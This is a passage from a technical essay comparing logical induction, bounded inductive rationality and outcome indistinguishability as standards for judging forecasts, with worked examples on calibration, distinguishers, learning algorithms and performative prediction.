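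The failure comes from conditional bets. To bet on A only if B happens, a trader can buy a share of "A and B" and sell q shares of B, where q is the price it would pay for A given B. If B is false, both parts are worth nothing and the bet is void. Suppose one trader holds most of the money in the market. It bets that the payoff will be 0.5 if the agent takes the 5, which is correct, and about 0 if the agent takes the 10, which is wrong. The agent therefore takes the 5, the wrong bets are void, and the trader can repeat them the next day without losing anything. The market correctly prices "the agent takes the 10" near 0, but the expected payoff of taking the 10 is a ratio of two prices near 0, and the criterion does little to control such ratios.

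In a comment on the post, Sam Eisenstat replied that this case could be fixed simply by making the market respect the logical connectives exactly and give probability 1 to everything already proved. A proof that taking the 10 yields a payoff of 1 is easy to find, so the market's expected payoff for the 10 would be right. This only works when such a proof can be found. Another commenter proposed adding rich traders who keep the probability of every action above some minimum. Eisenstat pointed out that this would not hurt the misleading trader, who loses money only if the agent actually takes the 10 sometimes.

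The agent could explore instead. Whenever the price of "the agent takes the 10" falls below 1 cent, the agent takes the 10, and it does the same for the 5. That sentence then resembles the 80-cent sentence, because its price can't stay below 1 cent without making it true. The agent tries each action at least about one day in a hundred, on days that efficient traders cannot predict, and it learns to take the 10 on about 99% of days.

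Garrabrant objects that deliberately taking a bad action one time in a hundred could be disastrous, and that an exploring agent can learn the wrong lesson if its payoff depends on what others expect of it. Suppose the agent gets the amount it takes plus 100 times the market's price for "the agent takes the 5". An agent known to take the 5 nearly always would get about 5 + 99 = 104, and one known to take the 10 would get about 10 + 1 = 11. But the market can't predict which days the agent will explore, so on those days the price is the same whichever amount the agent takes. All the agent's evidence therefore shows that the 10 pays 5 more, so it learns to take the 10 and gets about 11.

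Another of Garrabrant's problems remains even if the predictor is very powerful. An agent chooses between 5 and 10 after seeing a coin toss that the predictor doesn't see. On tails the agent gets only the amount it takes. On heads it also gets up to 100, and this extra amount rises with the probability the predictor assigns to the agent taking the 5 on tails. An agent that takes the 5 on tails and the 10 on heads averages (5 + 110)/2 = 57.5. An agent that relies on a logical inductor averages about 10. It takes the 10 either way, because on tails it gains nothing by taking the 5, and on heads it can't change what it would have done on tails. A reasoner with ordinary probabilities could go back to its beliefs from before the toss and choose a plan for both results. Garrabrant did not know how to do this under logical uncertainty, because a logical inductor has no original set of beliefs to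 go back to.

### Judging only the options taken

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem of untaken options by never assigning them a value. In each round their agent chooses an option, estimates its reward as a number between 0 and 1, and then receives the reward. A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. For any chosen collection of hypotheses, such as all those that run within a certain time, the agent must meet two conditions:

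- In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendation in some rounds. In those tests, the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

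An agent that always takes the 5 fails the second condition. Consider the hypothesis that taking the 10 yields a reward of 1. An agent that estimates 0.5 rejects this hypothesis in every round, so it has to test the hypothesis by taking the 10. Every test yields exactly 1, so the reward never falls short, and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times. From some round on, its estimate must therefore be 1. By the first condition, its average reward must then approach 1, and only the 10 gives that much.

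The approach also handles a choice that works like the 80-cent sentence. One option pays ½ for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain option in this round, and 0 otherwise. If an agent knew both values, it would choose the higher one, which would make its knowledge false. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent instead learns to take the certain option nearly every time. A hypothesis that recommends this option and promises ½ is always accurate, so the agent's average reward must reach at least ½, and the other option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it.

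The algorithm holds an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids up to the reward it promises, but no more than its wealth. The winner chooses the agent's action, pays its bid and collects the reward. The winning bid is also the agent's estimate of the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, so it can always be tested again, but the allowance per round shrinks to zero.

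Overestimates have to come out of these allowances. Over a million rounds the allowances of all the hypotheses add up to about 24, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 a round on average. Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 0.9 and delivers 0.1, while a rival reliably earns 0.5 and bids that much. Each win uses up at least 0.4 of the first hypothesis's allowance, which is about 14.4 over a million rounds, so it can win only about 35 times. The agent therefore comes to test a bad idea only rarely, whereas the exploring agent above keeps trying it one day in a hundred.

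Oesterheld and colleagues' criterion differs in several ways from being unexploitable in a market. A logical inductor has to price every sentence and accept bets in both directions, so prices that stay too low count against it as much as prices that stay too high. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent estimates only its own reward, and it may underestimate that reward forever. In the market, the trader with the misleading conditional bets keeps its money because those bets are never tested. A hypothesis in the auction has influence only when it wins, and the agent then does what it recommends. This simpler approach leaves the agent without coherent beliefs about related claims, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified criterion could provide them.

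Their agent also needs much less computation. If every hypothesis takes at most about g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs only slightly more. Except in trivial cases, the same number of steps is not enough.

In the usual theory of learning from experts, an agent does well if it has little regret, meaning it earns nearly as much as the best single expert would have. Measuring regret requires knowing the rewards of options the agent didn't take. In the choice above, an agent that always takes the certain ½ could have earned 1 from the other option each round, so its regret grows by ½ a round. No agent can avoid this without randomizing. Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement because reducing regret can mean earning less.

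Their criterion leaves largely open which outcome two such agents reach when they play each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players who consult a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, so they defect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that their agents can instead settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play in which each gets more than it could guarantee for itself, including nearly constant cooperation. Cooperation can last if each agent happens to test defection in rounds when the other defects too, because defecting then never brings the higher reward predicted for it. But the result also covers agents that both defect in nearly every round, since occasional mutual cooperation gives each slightly more than it could guarantee for itself.

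## Outcome indistinguishability

A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years can't check that number directly, because the patient either survives or doesn't, and the five years happen only once. If many patients had identical records, the doctor could count how many survived, but a record that includes a whole genome usually fits only one person.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes judging a predictor by how well it imitates real outcomes. Each patient is assigned an artificial outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the forecast. If no test in a chosen class can tell the real outcomes from the artificial ones, those tests provide no evidence against the forecasts.

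The real outcomes may be fixed in advance. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient test can tell the two groups apart. A 50% survival forecast for everyone is wrong about every patient, yet no efficient test can refute it. The same applies to forecasts of a distant digit of pi.

### The definition

A predictor p assigns each case x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, and the cases come at random from a fixed population. A distinguisher A is an algorithm that receives a case and an outcome and either accepts or rejects. It may toss coins. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable, for a class of distinguishers and a margin ε, if every A in the class satisfies

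| Pr[A accepts (x, y)] − Pr[A accepts (x, ỹ)] | ≤ ε

The real outcome for x is y, and ỹ is an artificial outcome that is 1 with probability p(x). The distinguisher's advantage is the difference between its probability of accepting y and its probability of accepting ỹ.

Suppose half of the patients are under 50, and that 90% of the younger patients and 50% of the older ones survive. A predictor that assigns everyone a 70% chance of survival is right on average, so a distinguisher that accepts every survivor has no advantage. A distinguisher that accepts only survivors under 50 accepts 45% of the real cases and 35% of the artificial ones, so its advantage is 0.1.

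Statisticians usually design tests that a good forecaster should pass. Outcome indistinguishability only requires each distinguisher to accept equally often on real outcomes and on outcomes sampled from the forecaster's predictions, so accepting is neither good nor bad.

The class of distinguishers determines how strict the definition is. If the class contains a distinguisher for every possible group of patients, the forecasts must be close to the true probabilities for nearly everyone. For digits of pi, the predictor would again have to know the digits.

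Outcome indistinguishability also depends on withholding the true probabilities from the distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues consider a version in which a distinguisher receives a case, its real outcome y and a probability q, and has to tell whether q is the true probability or the forecast. One distinguisher accepts with probability 1 − |y − q|. If the outcomes are fixed in advance, the true probabilities are all 0 or 1, so this distinguisher always accepts them. Its acceptance rate for the forecasts is lower by their average error. The forecasts therefore pass only if their average error is at most ε, which is impossible for a predictor that can't do the underlying computation.

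The margin ε applies to distinguishers that see one case at a time. A distinguisher that sees m cases together can add up small advantages. Dwork and colleagues show that a single-case margin of ε/m guarantees a margin of ε on m cases, at least if the distinguishers may also query the predictor. For example, a single-case margin of 0.00005 guarantees a margin of 0.05 against a board that examines 1,000 patient files.

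### Four levels of access

A distinguisher becomes more powerful if it can also examine the predictor. Dwork and colleagues define four levels, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a program for predicting survival:

- No access. The board sees only patients and outcomes. It might accept if the patient is under 50 and survived.
- Sample access. The board also sees the forecast for the patient in question. It might accept if the forecast was 100% and the patient died.
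- Oracle access. The board may ask the program for its forecast on any patient, including invented ones. It might accept if the patient survived and the program's forecast would have been lower for the same patient ten years younger.
- Code access. The board may read the program itself. It might accept if the patient survived and the program has a separate rule for the patient's hospital.

The example test for sample access catches a fault that boards without access can miss. Suppose every patient has a 50% chance of survival, and a program forecasts 0% or 100% based on a scrambled version of the patient's number. In any simple group, about half of the forecasts are 100% and about half of the patients survive, so a board without access finds no fault. But a quarter of all real patients die despite a forecast of 100%, and no artificial patient does.

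Oracle access adds power because the board can choose its questions after it has seen the patient. If it has to ask its questions beforehand and condense the answers into a short note, it gains nothing over sample access. This is because we can add a sample-access distinguisher for every possible note, with the note built in, and a predictor that withstands all of these also withstands the board.

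### Averages and calibration within groups

The two lower levels are equivalent to conditions that fairness researchers had already studied. No-access indistinguishability corresponds to multi-accuracy, which requires the average forecast for each group in a given collection to be close to that group's share of positive outcomes. Sample-access indistinguishability corresponds to multicalibration.

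Each group defines a distinguisher that accepts a case if it belongs to the group and its outcome is 1. The distinguisher's advantage is the gap between the group's average forecast and its average outcome, multiplied by the group's share of the population. If the smallest group contains 10% of the patients and every group's gap must stay within 5 percentage points, limiting the advantage to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 is enough.

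Conversely, each distinguisher defines two groups, the cases it would accept with outcome 1 and those it would accept with outcome 0. If the average forecast in both groups is accurate to within ε/2, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε. Checking whether a case belongs to a group takes about as much computation as running the distinguisher, so efficient distinguishers define groups that are easy to recognise.

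Multicalibration splits the groups further by forecast, for example into patients under 50 with a forecast of about 80%. The margins have to be much smaller as a result. The proof uses a margin of α²γ/m, where α is the allowed calibration error, γ is the smallest group's share of the population, and m is the number of different forecast values. With α = 0.05, γ = 0.1 and m = 20, this is 0.0000125. In the other direction, from multicalibration to indistinguishability, the margins differ by only a factor of four.

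### Learning an indistinguishable predictor

Dwork and colleagues give one algorithm for all four levels:

1. Start with a forecast of ½ for every case.
2. Estimate each distinguisher's advantage Δ, keeping its sign: the rate at which it accepts real outcomes minus the rate at which it accepts artificial ones.
3. If every Δ is between −ε and ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a distinguisher A whose Δ is outside this range. For each case, let δ(x) be 1 if A accepts only outcome 1, −1 if it accepts only outcome 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference to it.
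5. Change each forecast from p(x) to p(x) + (Δ/2)·δ(x), cut off at 0 and 1, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a program prints 1 on odd inputs and 0 on even ones, and the only distinguisher accepts if the input is odd and the output is 1. It accepts half of the real cases. With forecasts of ½, it accepts a quarter of the artificial ones, so Δ = 0.25, and the forecast on odd inputs rises to 0.625. The distinguisher now accepts 31.25% of the artificial cases, so Δ = 0.1875, and the forecast rises to about 0.72. With ε = 0.05, the algorithm stops after six corrections, at a forecast of about 0.91 on odd inputs. The forecast on even inputs stays at ½ because the distinguisher rejects all of them, whatever the output.

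The algorithm always stops, because each correction brings the forecasts closer to the true probabilities. Write p*(x) for the true probability and measure the distance by a potential, which is the average of (p*(x) − p(x))² over all cases. A short calculation shows that

Δ = average of (p*(x) − p(x))·δ(x)

so a successful distinguisher also shows in which direction the forecasts are wrong. The correction lowers the potential by at least

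Δ² − Δ²/4 = ¾Δ²

and cutting the forecasts off at 0 and 1 can only lower it further. Since Δ is more than ε in size, every correction lowers the potential by more than ¾ε². The potential starts at ¼ or less, because every forecast starts at ½, and it can't go below zero. The algorithm therefore makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 133 for ε = 0.05. The proof uses p*, but the algorithm only needs examples of real outcomes.

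The limit on corrections does not depend on the number of distinguishers or on how complicated the real outcomes are. If each round uses fresh examples, the total data needed grows like the logarithm of the number of distinguishers, divided by ε⁴. Going from a thousand distinguishers to a million therefore roughly doubles the data, but it makes the search in step 2 a thousand times longer if the algorithm tries them one by one. Dwork and colleagues do not expect a much faster search for arbitrary classes, because it would solve learning problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

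### What oracle and code access cost

For the two lower levels, each correction adds two copies of a distinguisher to the predictor, so if the distinguishers are circuits with at most s gates, the finished predictor needs on the order of s/ε² gates.

With oracle access, the distinguisher in each correction may query the current predictor, so the new predictor has to contain copies of the old one. If a distinguisher makes q queries, each correction can multiply the predictor's size by about 2q + 1. With ten queries, that factor is 21, and 133 corrections could multiply the size by about 10^176. The general bound is s·q^(O(1/ε²)), where O(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε².

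If the distinguishers can read the predictor's code and run in time polynomial in its length, the predictor's size is doubly exponential in 1/ε². In all these cases, the predictor's size still does not depend on how hard the real outcomes are to compute.

Dwork and colleagues also prove that some of this growth is unavoidable, using the problem of counting cliques. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all connected to one another, so a 3-clique is a triangle. In a network of n points, the best known counting methods take a number of steps that grows like a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

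One can count the k-cliques in a network by counting the (k − 1)-cliques among each point's neighbours, adding up these counts and dividing by k. For example, if four points are all connected, each point has three neighbours with three links between them. The sum is 12, so there are 12/3 = 4 triangles.

The proof lets each case consist of a network and a clique size, with an outcome computed from the number of cliques of that size. The distinguisher for size k needs to know the right outcome, and it finds it by asking the predictor about cliques of size k − 1 in the neighbours' networks. So the distinguisher for triangles relies on the predictor's answers about links, the one for 4-cliques on its answers about triangles, and so on. Each distinguisher takes only about n³ steps. The predictor can pass all the tests only if it is mostly right about the largest size, which takes far longer. (The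 predictor may be wrong on a few cases, so a distinguisher spreads each question over several random-looking networks and combines the answers.)

If every randomised algorithm for counting k-cliques takes at least about n^(αk) steps for some constant α, then no predictor that runs substantially faster than this can pass the tests with a margin of ε = 1/(100k). The predictor's running time must therefore grow exponentially in 1/ε, while the upper bound has 1/ε² in the exponent.

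At the two lower levels, by contrast, a predictor that withstands simple tests can itself be simple. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors of risk scores, for example in the criminal courts, should at least be able to query the program, since tests based only on past forecasts are much weaker.

A further lower bound assumes BPP ≠ PSPACE, meaning that some problems solvable with polynomial memory have no randomised polynomial-time algorithm. Under this assumption, there is a set of polynomially many polynomial-time distinguishers such that, for any polynomial-time predictor, at least one of them can tell the predicted outcomes from the real ones. The margin by which it can do so shrinks as the cases get longer, and the real outcomes may take exponential time to compute.

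### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

One argument for the clique assumption came from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted in October 2026. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a formula made of three-part clauses. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)) steps. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, so the counting version of the hypothesis is false too.

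If someone could count k-cliques in n^(o(k)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than k, the counting version would be false. Believing the counting version therefore required believing that clique counting is hard, but this reason for believing it no longer applies.

The clique assumption may still be true. A fast clique algorithm would have given a fast algorithm for 3-SAT, but nobody has shown the converse. Fortnow makes the same point about all the lower bounds that rested on the hypothesis. Dwork and colleagues assume directly that clique counting is hard, so their theorem still holds, though there is now less reason to believe its assumption. They also mention a separate conjecture that the fastest known clique algorithms are the best possible, and links to conjectures about two other problems.

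The refutation does not affect the bound based on BPP ≠ PSPACE. The new algorithms still take much more than polynomial time, and according to Computational Complexity, OpenAI's algorithm gives no new results for some other well-known hard problems, such as the travelling salesman problem.

### Easy stand-ins for hard functions

The learning algorithm is older than the definition. Dwork and colleagues trace it partly to Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan, whose 2009 paper on regularity and boosting proved what is now known as a regularity lemma. It covers any function g that assigns 0 or 1 to each case, however hard g is to compute. Given a class of tests and a margin ε, there is a function h, with values between 0 and 1, such that every test f in the class satisfies

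| average of f(x)·(g(x) − h(x)) | ≤ ε

One can compute h by running on the order of 1/ε² tests from the class and combining their results with a few simple operations. So h is only moderately harder to compute than the tests, even if g is infeasible to compute. The falling-potential argument proves this, with g in place of the true probabilities.

Since h(x) is between 0 and 1, we can treat it as the probability that g(x) is 1. The lemma then replaces a fixed, hard computation with weighted coins whose probabilities are easy to compute, and no test in the class can distinguish the two. This is a finite form of logical uncertainty. For example, let x range over the positions from 10^30 to 2 × 10^30 in the decimal expansion of pi, and let g(x) be 1 if the digit there is a 7. If no test in the class can pick out positions where sevens are noticeably more or less common than one in ten, the constant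 h(x) = 0.1 is enough. If some test can, the algorithm adjusts the probabilities at those positions.

The probability depends on the tests, the margin and the range of positions, so a single digit has no probability of its own. With ε = 0.01, h may be 0 at a hundredth of the positions, including ones where the digit is a 7, since those positions add at most 0.01 to any test's advantage. Finding h with the learning algorithm also requires examples of g, which means computing some of the digits.

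### Forecasting one case at a time

The learning algorithm works with a fixed population. In an online version, the cases arrive one at a time, in any order, and an opponent may choose the outcomes. Perdomo and Recht point out that defensive forecasting is closely related to outcome indistinguishability. In a single round, the difference between a distinguisher's response to the real outcome y and its average response to an artificial one is

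δ(x, p)·(y − p)

which has the same form as a bettor's gain. The distinguisher's advantage is the average of this quantity over all rounds.

In *From Fairness to Infinity*, Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024) slightly modify Vovk's method of balancing past errors on similar forecasts to get an online algorithm. They use it to predict which new links will form in a growing network, such as one of professional contacts. There may be infinitely many distinguishers, and they can look at the two people a link would connect and at the contacts around each of them.

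A short calculation gives the rate for m distinguishers whose δ varies continuously with the forecast. For each distinguisher, keep a running total of δ(x, p)·(y − p), and let Q be the sum of the squares of these totals. Let S(p) be the sum, over all distinguishers, of the current total times δ(x, p). When a new outcome arrives, Q changes by

2·S(p)·(y − p) + (y − p)²·(sum of the squares of the δ's)

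The stake S is continuous, so the forecaster can choose p to make the first term zero or negative whatever the outcome. The second term is at most m. After T rounds, Q is at most mT, so each total is at most √(mT) in absolute value and each advantage is at most √(m/T). With 100 distinguishers and a million rounds, the bound on each advantage is 0.01. The same calculation works for infinitely many distinguishers if the sum of the squares of the δ's is finite and there is a formula for S.

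With a million distinguishers and a million rounds, this bound is 1, which is useless. The capital argument of Vovk and colleagues, with a buyer and a seller for every distinguisher, gives a better bound. With the best choice of stakes, every advantage is at most 2√(ln(2m)/T), which is about 0.008 for a million distinguishers and 0.005 for 100. But with a million distinguishers, the forecaster has to keep track of two million bettors.

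Both bounds shrink like 1/√T, which is faster than the 1/T^(1/3) rate for ordinary calibration with random rounding. Calibration is slower because it checks the forecasts near each grid value, which takes more tests as the grid becomes finer.

### Forecasts that influence social outcomes

In the online protocol the opponent sees the forecast before choosing the outcome, so the guarantee also holds when people react to forecasts. Social scientists such as Robert Merton, Oskar Morgenstern and Herbert Simon discussed in the 20th century whether anyone can predict events that respond to predictions. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) uses outcome indistinguishability to show that an efficient method can always predict such events accurately, however the forecasts affect them. It also shows that these accurate forecasts are often undesirable.

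A forecast can be both accurate and harmful. Suppose a bank's customers read a published forecast of the probability that it will fail. If the forecast is 30% or less, few customers withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 10%. If the forecast is 70% or more, there is a run on the bank, and it fails with probability 90%. In between, the probability of failure rises linearly. Only forecasts of 10%, 50% and 90% are accurate, and a forecaster judged only on accuracy has no reason to prefer one of these over the others. If similar banks always get a forecast of 90%, the record will be perfectly calibrated and nine in ten of them will fail.

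*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) proposes a predictor that takes the case and the forecast or decision people will see, and gives the probability of the outcome given that forecast or decision. For the bank, it would give 10% if the published forecast is 10%, and 90% if it is 90%. Anyone who wants the bank to survive can see which forecast to publish.

The paper extends outcome indistinguishability to such predictors. Its distinguishers compare the losses a decision rule would cause under the predicted outcomes with those it causes under the real ones. If the two are nearly the same for every rule and every loss function in a collection, the best rule according to the predictor is also close to the best in reality. One predictor can then serve people with different aims, such as a regulator who wants to prevent bank failures and an investor who wants to know about them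 early. But to learn what happens when the published forecast is 90%, someone has to publish that forecast for some banks, or find records of cases where someone did.

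## Logical induction and outcome indistinguishability compared

Logical induction checks forecasts with traders, and outcome indistinguishability checks them with distinguishers. For a single claim that is eventually settled, every distinguisher corresponds to a trader, and the distinguisher's advantage equals the trader's average profit. Some theorems about logical inductors therefore apply to distinguishers too. The two standards differ more over related claims, claims that are never settled, and claims about the forecasts themselves. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison.

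### Turning a distinguisher into a trader

Take a claim with forecast p and outcome o, where o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose a distinguisher A accepts with probability A(1) when it sees the outcome 1 and with probability A(0) when it sees the outcome 0. Both probabilities may depend on the claim and on the forecast. Because o is either 0 or 1, A accepts the real outcome with probability

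A(o) = A(0) + o·(A(1) − A(0))

An artificial outcome is 1 with probability p, so A accepts it with probability

p·A(1) + (1 − p)·A(0) = A(0) + p·(A(1) − A(0))

The difference between the two probabilities is

(o − p)·(A(1) − A(0))

A trader who buys A(1) − A(0) shares at price p makes exactly this profit, because each share costs p and pays o. The trader buys one share if the distinguisher accepts only the outcome 1, sells one if it accepts only the outcome 0, and does nothing if the distinguisher's decision doesn't depend on the outcome.

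We can also turn a trader into a distinguisher. Suppose the trader orders S shares, where S is between −1 and 1. If S is positive, the distinguisher accepts the outcome 1 with probability S and always rejects the outcome 0. If S is negative, it accepts the outcome 0 with probability −S and always rejects the outcome 1. In both cases A(1) − A(0) = S. If a trader orders up to ten shares at a time, we can first divide every order by ten.

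For example, suppose a market prices "the nth digit is a 7" at 10 cents for every n. Suppose also that 20% of the digits at even positions are 7s and none at odd positions are. One digit in ten is then a 7, so the forecasts are calibrated overall. A distinguisher that accepts every 7 has no advantage, since among 1,000 positions it accepts 100 real outcomes and about 100 artificial ones.

A distinguisher that accepts a 7 only at even positions still accepts 100 real outcomes but only about 50 artificial ones, so its advantage is 0.05. The matching trader buys a share at each of the 500 even positions, pays 50 dollars and collects 100. It earns 10 cents per share, or 5 cents per position averaged over all 1,000 positions, which equals the distinguisher's advantage. In calibration terms, the bias on even positions is −0.10, and the advantage is the bias with its sign reversed, multiplied by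 the fraction of claims the weighting selects.

*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) states indistinguishability in a similar form, requiring the forecaster's error to have almost no correlation with any function in a chosen class. When the function is A(1) − A(0), this means that no trader in the class makes a noticeable average profit.

### What a logical inductor guarantees against distinguishers

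The theorem on affine recurring unbiasedness gives a result about distinguishers. Suppose a polynomial-time program can write out a sequence of sentences, and the deductive process eventually settles each one. Let Aₙ(1) and Aₙ(0) be a distinguisher's acceptance probabilities on day n, given by efficiently written formulas that vary continuously with the prices. Let δₙ = Aₙ(1) − Aₙ(0), which lies between −1 and 1.

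The theorem applies to combinations of sentences, and here the combination for day n is simply δₙ shares of the nth sentence. Its price is δₙpₙ and its value is δₙoₙ. Counting every day fully, the theorem states that the average

[δ₁(o₁ − p₁) + … + δₙ(oₙ − pₙ)] / n

has 0 as a limit point. This average is the distinguisher's advantage over the first n days. So no efficient, continuous distinguisher can keep an advantage above 0.01 from some day on, or above any other fixed margin.

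The theorem for single sentences would not be enough for a distinguisher that accepts the outcome 1 on some days and 0 on others. The matching trader then sometimes buys and sometimes sells, and the bias on its purchases might come close to 0 on different days from the bias on its sales.

In the example, a logical inductor could not keep its price at 10 cents for every position. If the digits had no other pattern that an efficient trader could find, its price on day n would approach 20 cents at even positions and 0 at odd ones.

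The theorem's weights also let it cover rare cases. Suppose the forecasts are wrong only at square-numbered positions. Only 1,000 of the first million positions are squares, so these errors stay well within a margin of 0.01. A logical inductor can't keep making them, because a trader who bets only on squares could still make unlimited profit.

### Where the correspondence fails

Logical induction allows only traders whose orders vary continuously with the price, but a distinguisher may treat 49.99 cents and 50 cents very differently. For example, suppose each day has its own version of the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents". A distinguisher that accepts the outcome 1 when the price is below 50 cents, and the outcome 0 otherwise, accepts every real outcome. A logical inductor's price is close to 50 cents, so this distinguisher accepts only about half of the artificial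 outcomes. Its advantage is therefore about 0.5, and no market can make it smaller than 0.5.

Dwork and colleagues can allow such distinguishers because the outcomes in their setting do not depend on the forecasts. A patient's survival is the same whether the program forecasts 49% or 51%, so the algorithm can correct its forecasts without changing the outcomes.

Logical induction also gives a weaker guarantee about when an advantage will be small. In the example with sentences in blocks, the advantage of a distinguisher that accepts every true sentence keeps swinging between about 0.4 and −0.4. It returns to 0 infinitely often, as the theorem requires, but never stays within 0.05 of 0.

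Outcome indistinguishability avoids this problem by assuming random examples with known answers. If the population consists of the 1,111 sentences in the first four blocks, about nine in ten random examples come from the fourth block. Those sentences are false, so the learning algorithm lowers its forecasts for them almost at once, but it can do this only because someone has already computed the digit.

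Kusum's theorem gives a stronger result when every answer arrives before the next forecast. It applies to distinguishers that see only the forecast and the outcome, and whose acceptance probabilities a program can compute from the forecast. Their average advantage against Kusum's predictor converges to 0 on every sequence, although no ordinary computer can run that predictor.

Conversely, a predictor can be outcome indistinguishable and still lose unlimited amounts to a trader. If the allowed margin is 0.01, a distinguisher may keep an advantage of 0.01 forever. The matching trader then earns a cent per claim, and it exploits the market as long as its own losses stay bounded.

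A margin that shrinks to zero may not prevent exploitation either. Suppose a distinguisher's advantage on the nth claim is 1/(2√n). After 10,000 claims, its average advantage is only about 0.01 and still falling, but the matching trader has made about 100 dollars. After a million claims, the trader has made about 1,000 dollars. The online algorithms for outcome indistinguishability ensure that the average advantage shrinks at about this rate, so their guarantees do not rule out exploitation.

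### Related claims and claims that nobody settles

Distinguishers can detect some contradictions between forecasts. In the earlier example of a program that outputs 0, 1 or 2, each case could be an input paired with one of the three outputs, picked at random. The outcome is 1 if the program gives that output on that input and 0 otherwise, and the forecast is the probability that the outcome is 1. A distinguisher with oracle access can query all three forecasts for the same input. If they add up to more than 1, it accepts only the outcome 0, and if they add up to less than 1, it accepts only the outcome 1.

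This corresponds to selling or buying one of the three shares at random. Exactly one of the three claims is true, so the distinguisher's advantage is one third of the average gap between the sum of the forecasts and 1. If the margin is ε, the average gap is at most 3ε. With ε = 0.01, the sum differs from 100% by at most 3 percentage points on average. The calibrated forecasts from the earlier example, which add up to 150% on odd inputs and 50% on even ones, give this distinguisher an advantage of 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

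The distinguisher needs oracle access to see the two forecasts for claims other than the one it is given, and it also needs real outcomes. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to a sentence that the axioms can neither prove nor refute, and 60% to its negation. A trader can sell one share of each and keep 20 cents whether the sentence is true or false. Outcome indistinguishability does not apply to these forecasts, because a distinguisher has no real outcome to compare with an artificial one.

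Artificial outcomes can contradict each other even when every forecast is right. Suppose the three outputs are equally likely, so each claim gets a forecast of one third. If we draw each claim's outcome separately with that probability, exactly one of the three comes out true only 4/9 of the time. A distinguisher that sees all three outcomes together could soon tell these from real outcomes. Dwork and colleagues' result about distinguishers that see many cases does not apply here, because it covers cases drawn independently, and these three claims come as a group.

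A predictor can avoid this by forecasting a probability for each of the three output values and drawing one value at random with those probabilities. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) develops an online method for such outcomes, including those with several categories and those that are lists of numbers. The method is meant to produce a random model of the outcomes that no test in a chosen collection can refute from the data. A logical inductor does not need a separate method for related claims, because it also prices sentences such as "A and B".

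### Profit has a direction and acceptance does not

A trader's profit always counts against the forecasts, so each trader is a statistical test that a good forecaster should pass. For example, a forecaster might fail the test if a particular bettor, starting with 1 dollar and never going into debt, reaches 100 dollars. A forecaster who knew the true probabilities would fail this test at most 1% of the time.

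Dwork and colleagues cite a theorem that the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 about tests of this kind. Suppose everyone who knows the true probabilities passes a given test at least 99% of the time. Then some forecasting method that uses no information about where the outcomes come from also passes it at least 99% of the time, on any sequence of outcomes. Passing such a test is therefore poor evidence of knowledge. Sandroni's proof doesn't construct the method, but defensive forecasting provides one for tests based on continuous bets.

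A distinguisher may accept or reject for reasons unrelated to the quality of the forecasts. In one of Dwork and colleagues' examples, a distinguisher compares the survival rates of two groups of patients and rejects with a probability equal to the gap between them. If the real gap is 30 percentage points, it rejects 30% of the time. The forecaster has to reproduce the gap, so one who gave both groups the same chance of survival would fail.

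### Differences in scope, timing and power

| | Logical induction | Outcome indistinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the claims | Any sequence that a polynomial-time program can write out | Random cases from a fixed population, or any sequence in the online version |
| Guarantee | Every trader with bounded losses has bounded profit | Every distinguisher's advantage is at most ε |
| When it takes effect | After a time that nobody can compute in general | After an amount of data that one can calculate beforehand |
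| Tests | Every polynomial-time trader | A class that the user chooses |
| Forecaster's computing power | Greater than any single trader's | Depends on what the distinguishers may see |
| What the tests may see | All prices so far, and today's prices to finite precision | Nothing, one forecast, any forecast or the program |
| Claims about the forecasts | Allowed | Only in the online version, with continuous distinguishers |
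| Claims that nobody settles | Allowed | Not covered |

The difference in timing matters most to anyone who wants to check a forecaster. No finite record can show whether a market is a logical inductor, but an auditor can estimate a distinguisher's advantage by averaging (o − p)·(A(1) − A(0)) over a record of forecasts and outcomes. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of averages, about 350,000 new random cases are enough to estimate the advantages of a million distinguishers, all to within 0.01 of their true values, with 95% probability.

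Outcome indistinguishability and logical induction differ less in their tests than they appear to. A user of outcome indistinguishability has to decide which tests matter, while a logical inductor is tested against all the polynomial-time ones. But in any realistic amount of time, the order in which Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm lists the traders determines which patterns the market learns.

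### Can a forecaster be weaker than its testers?

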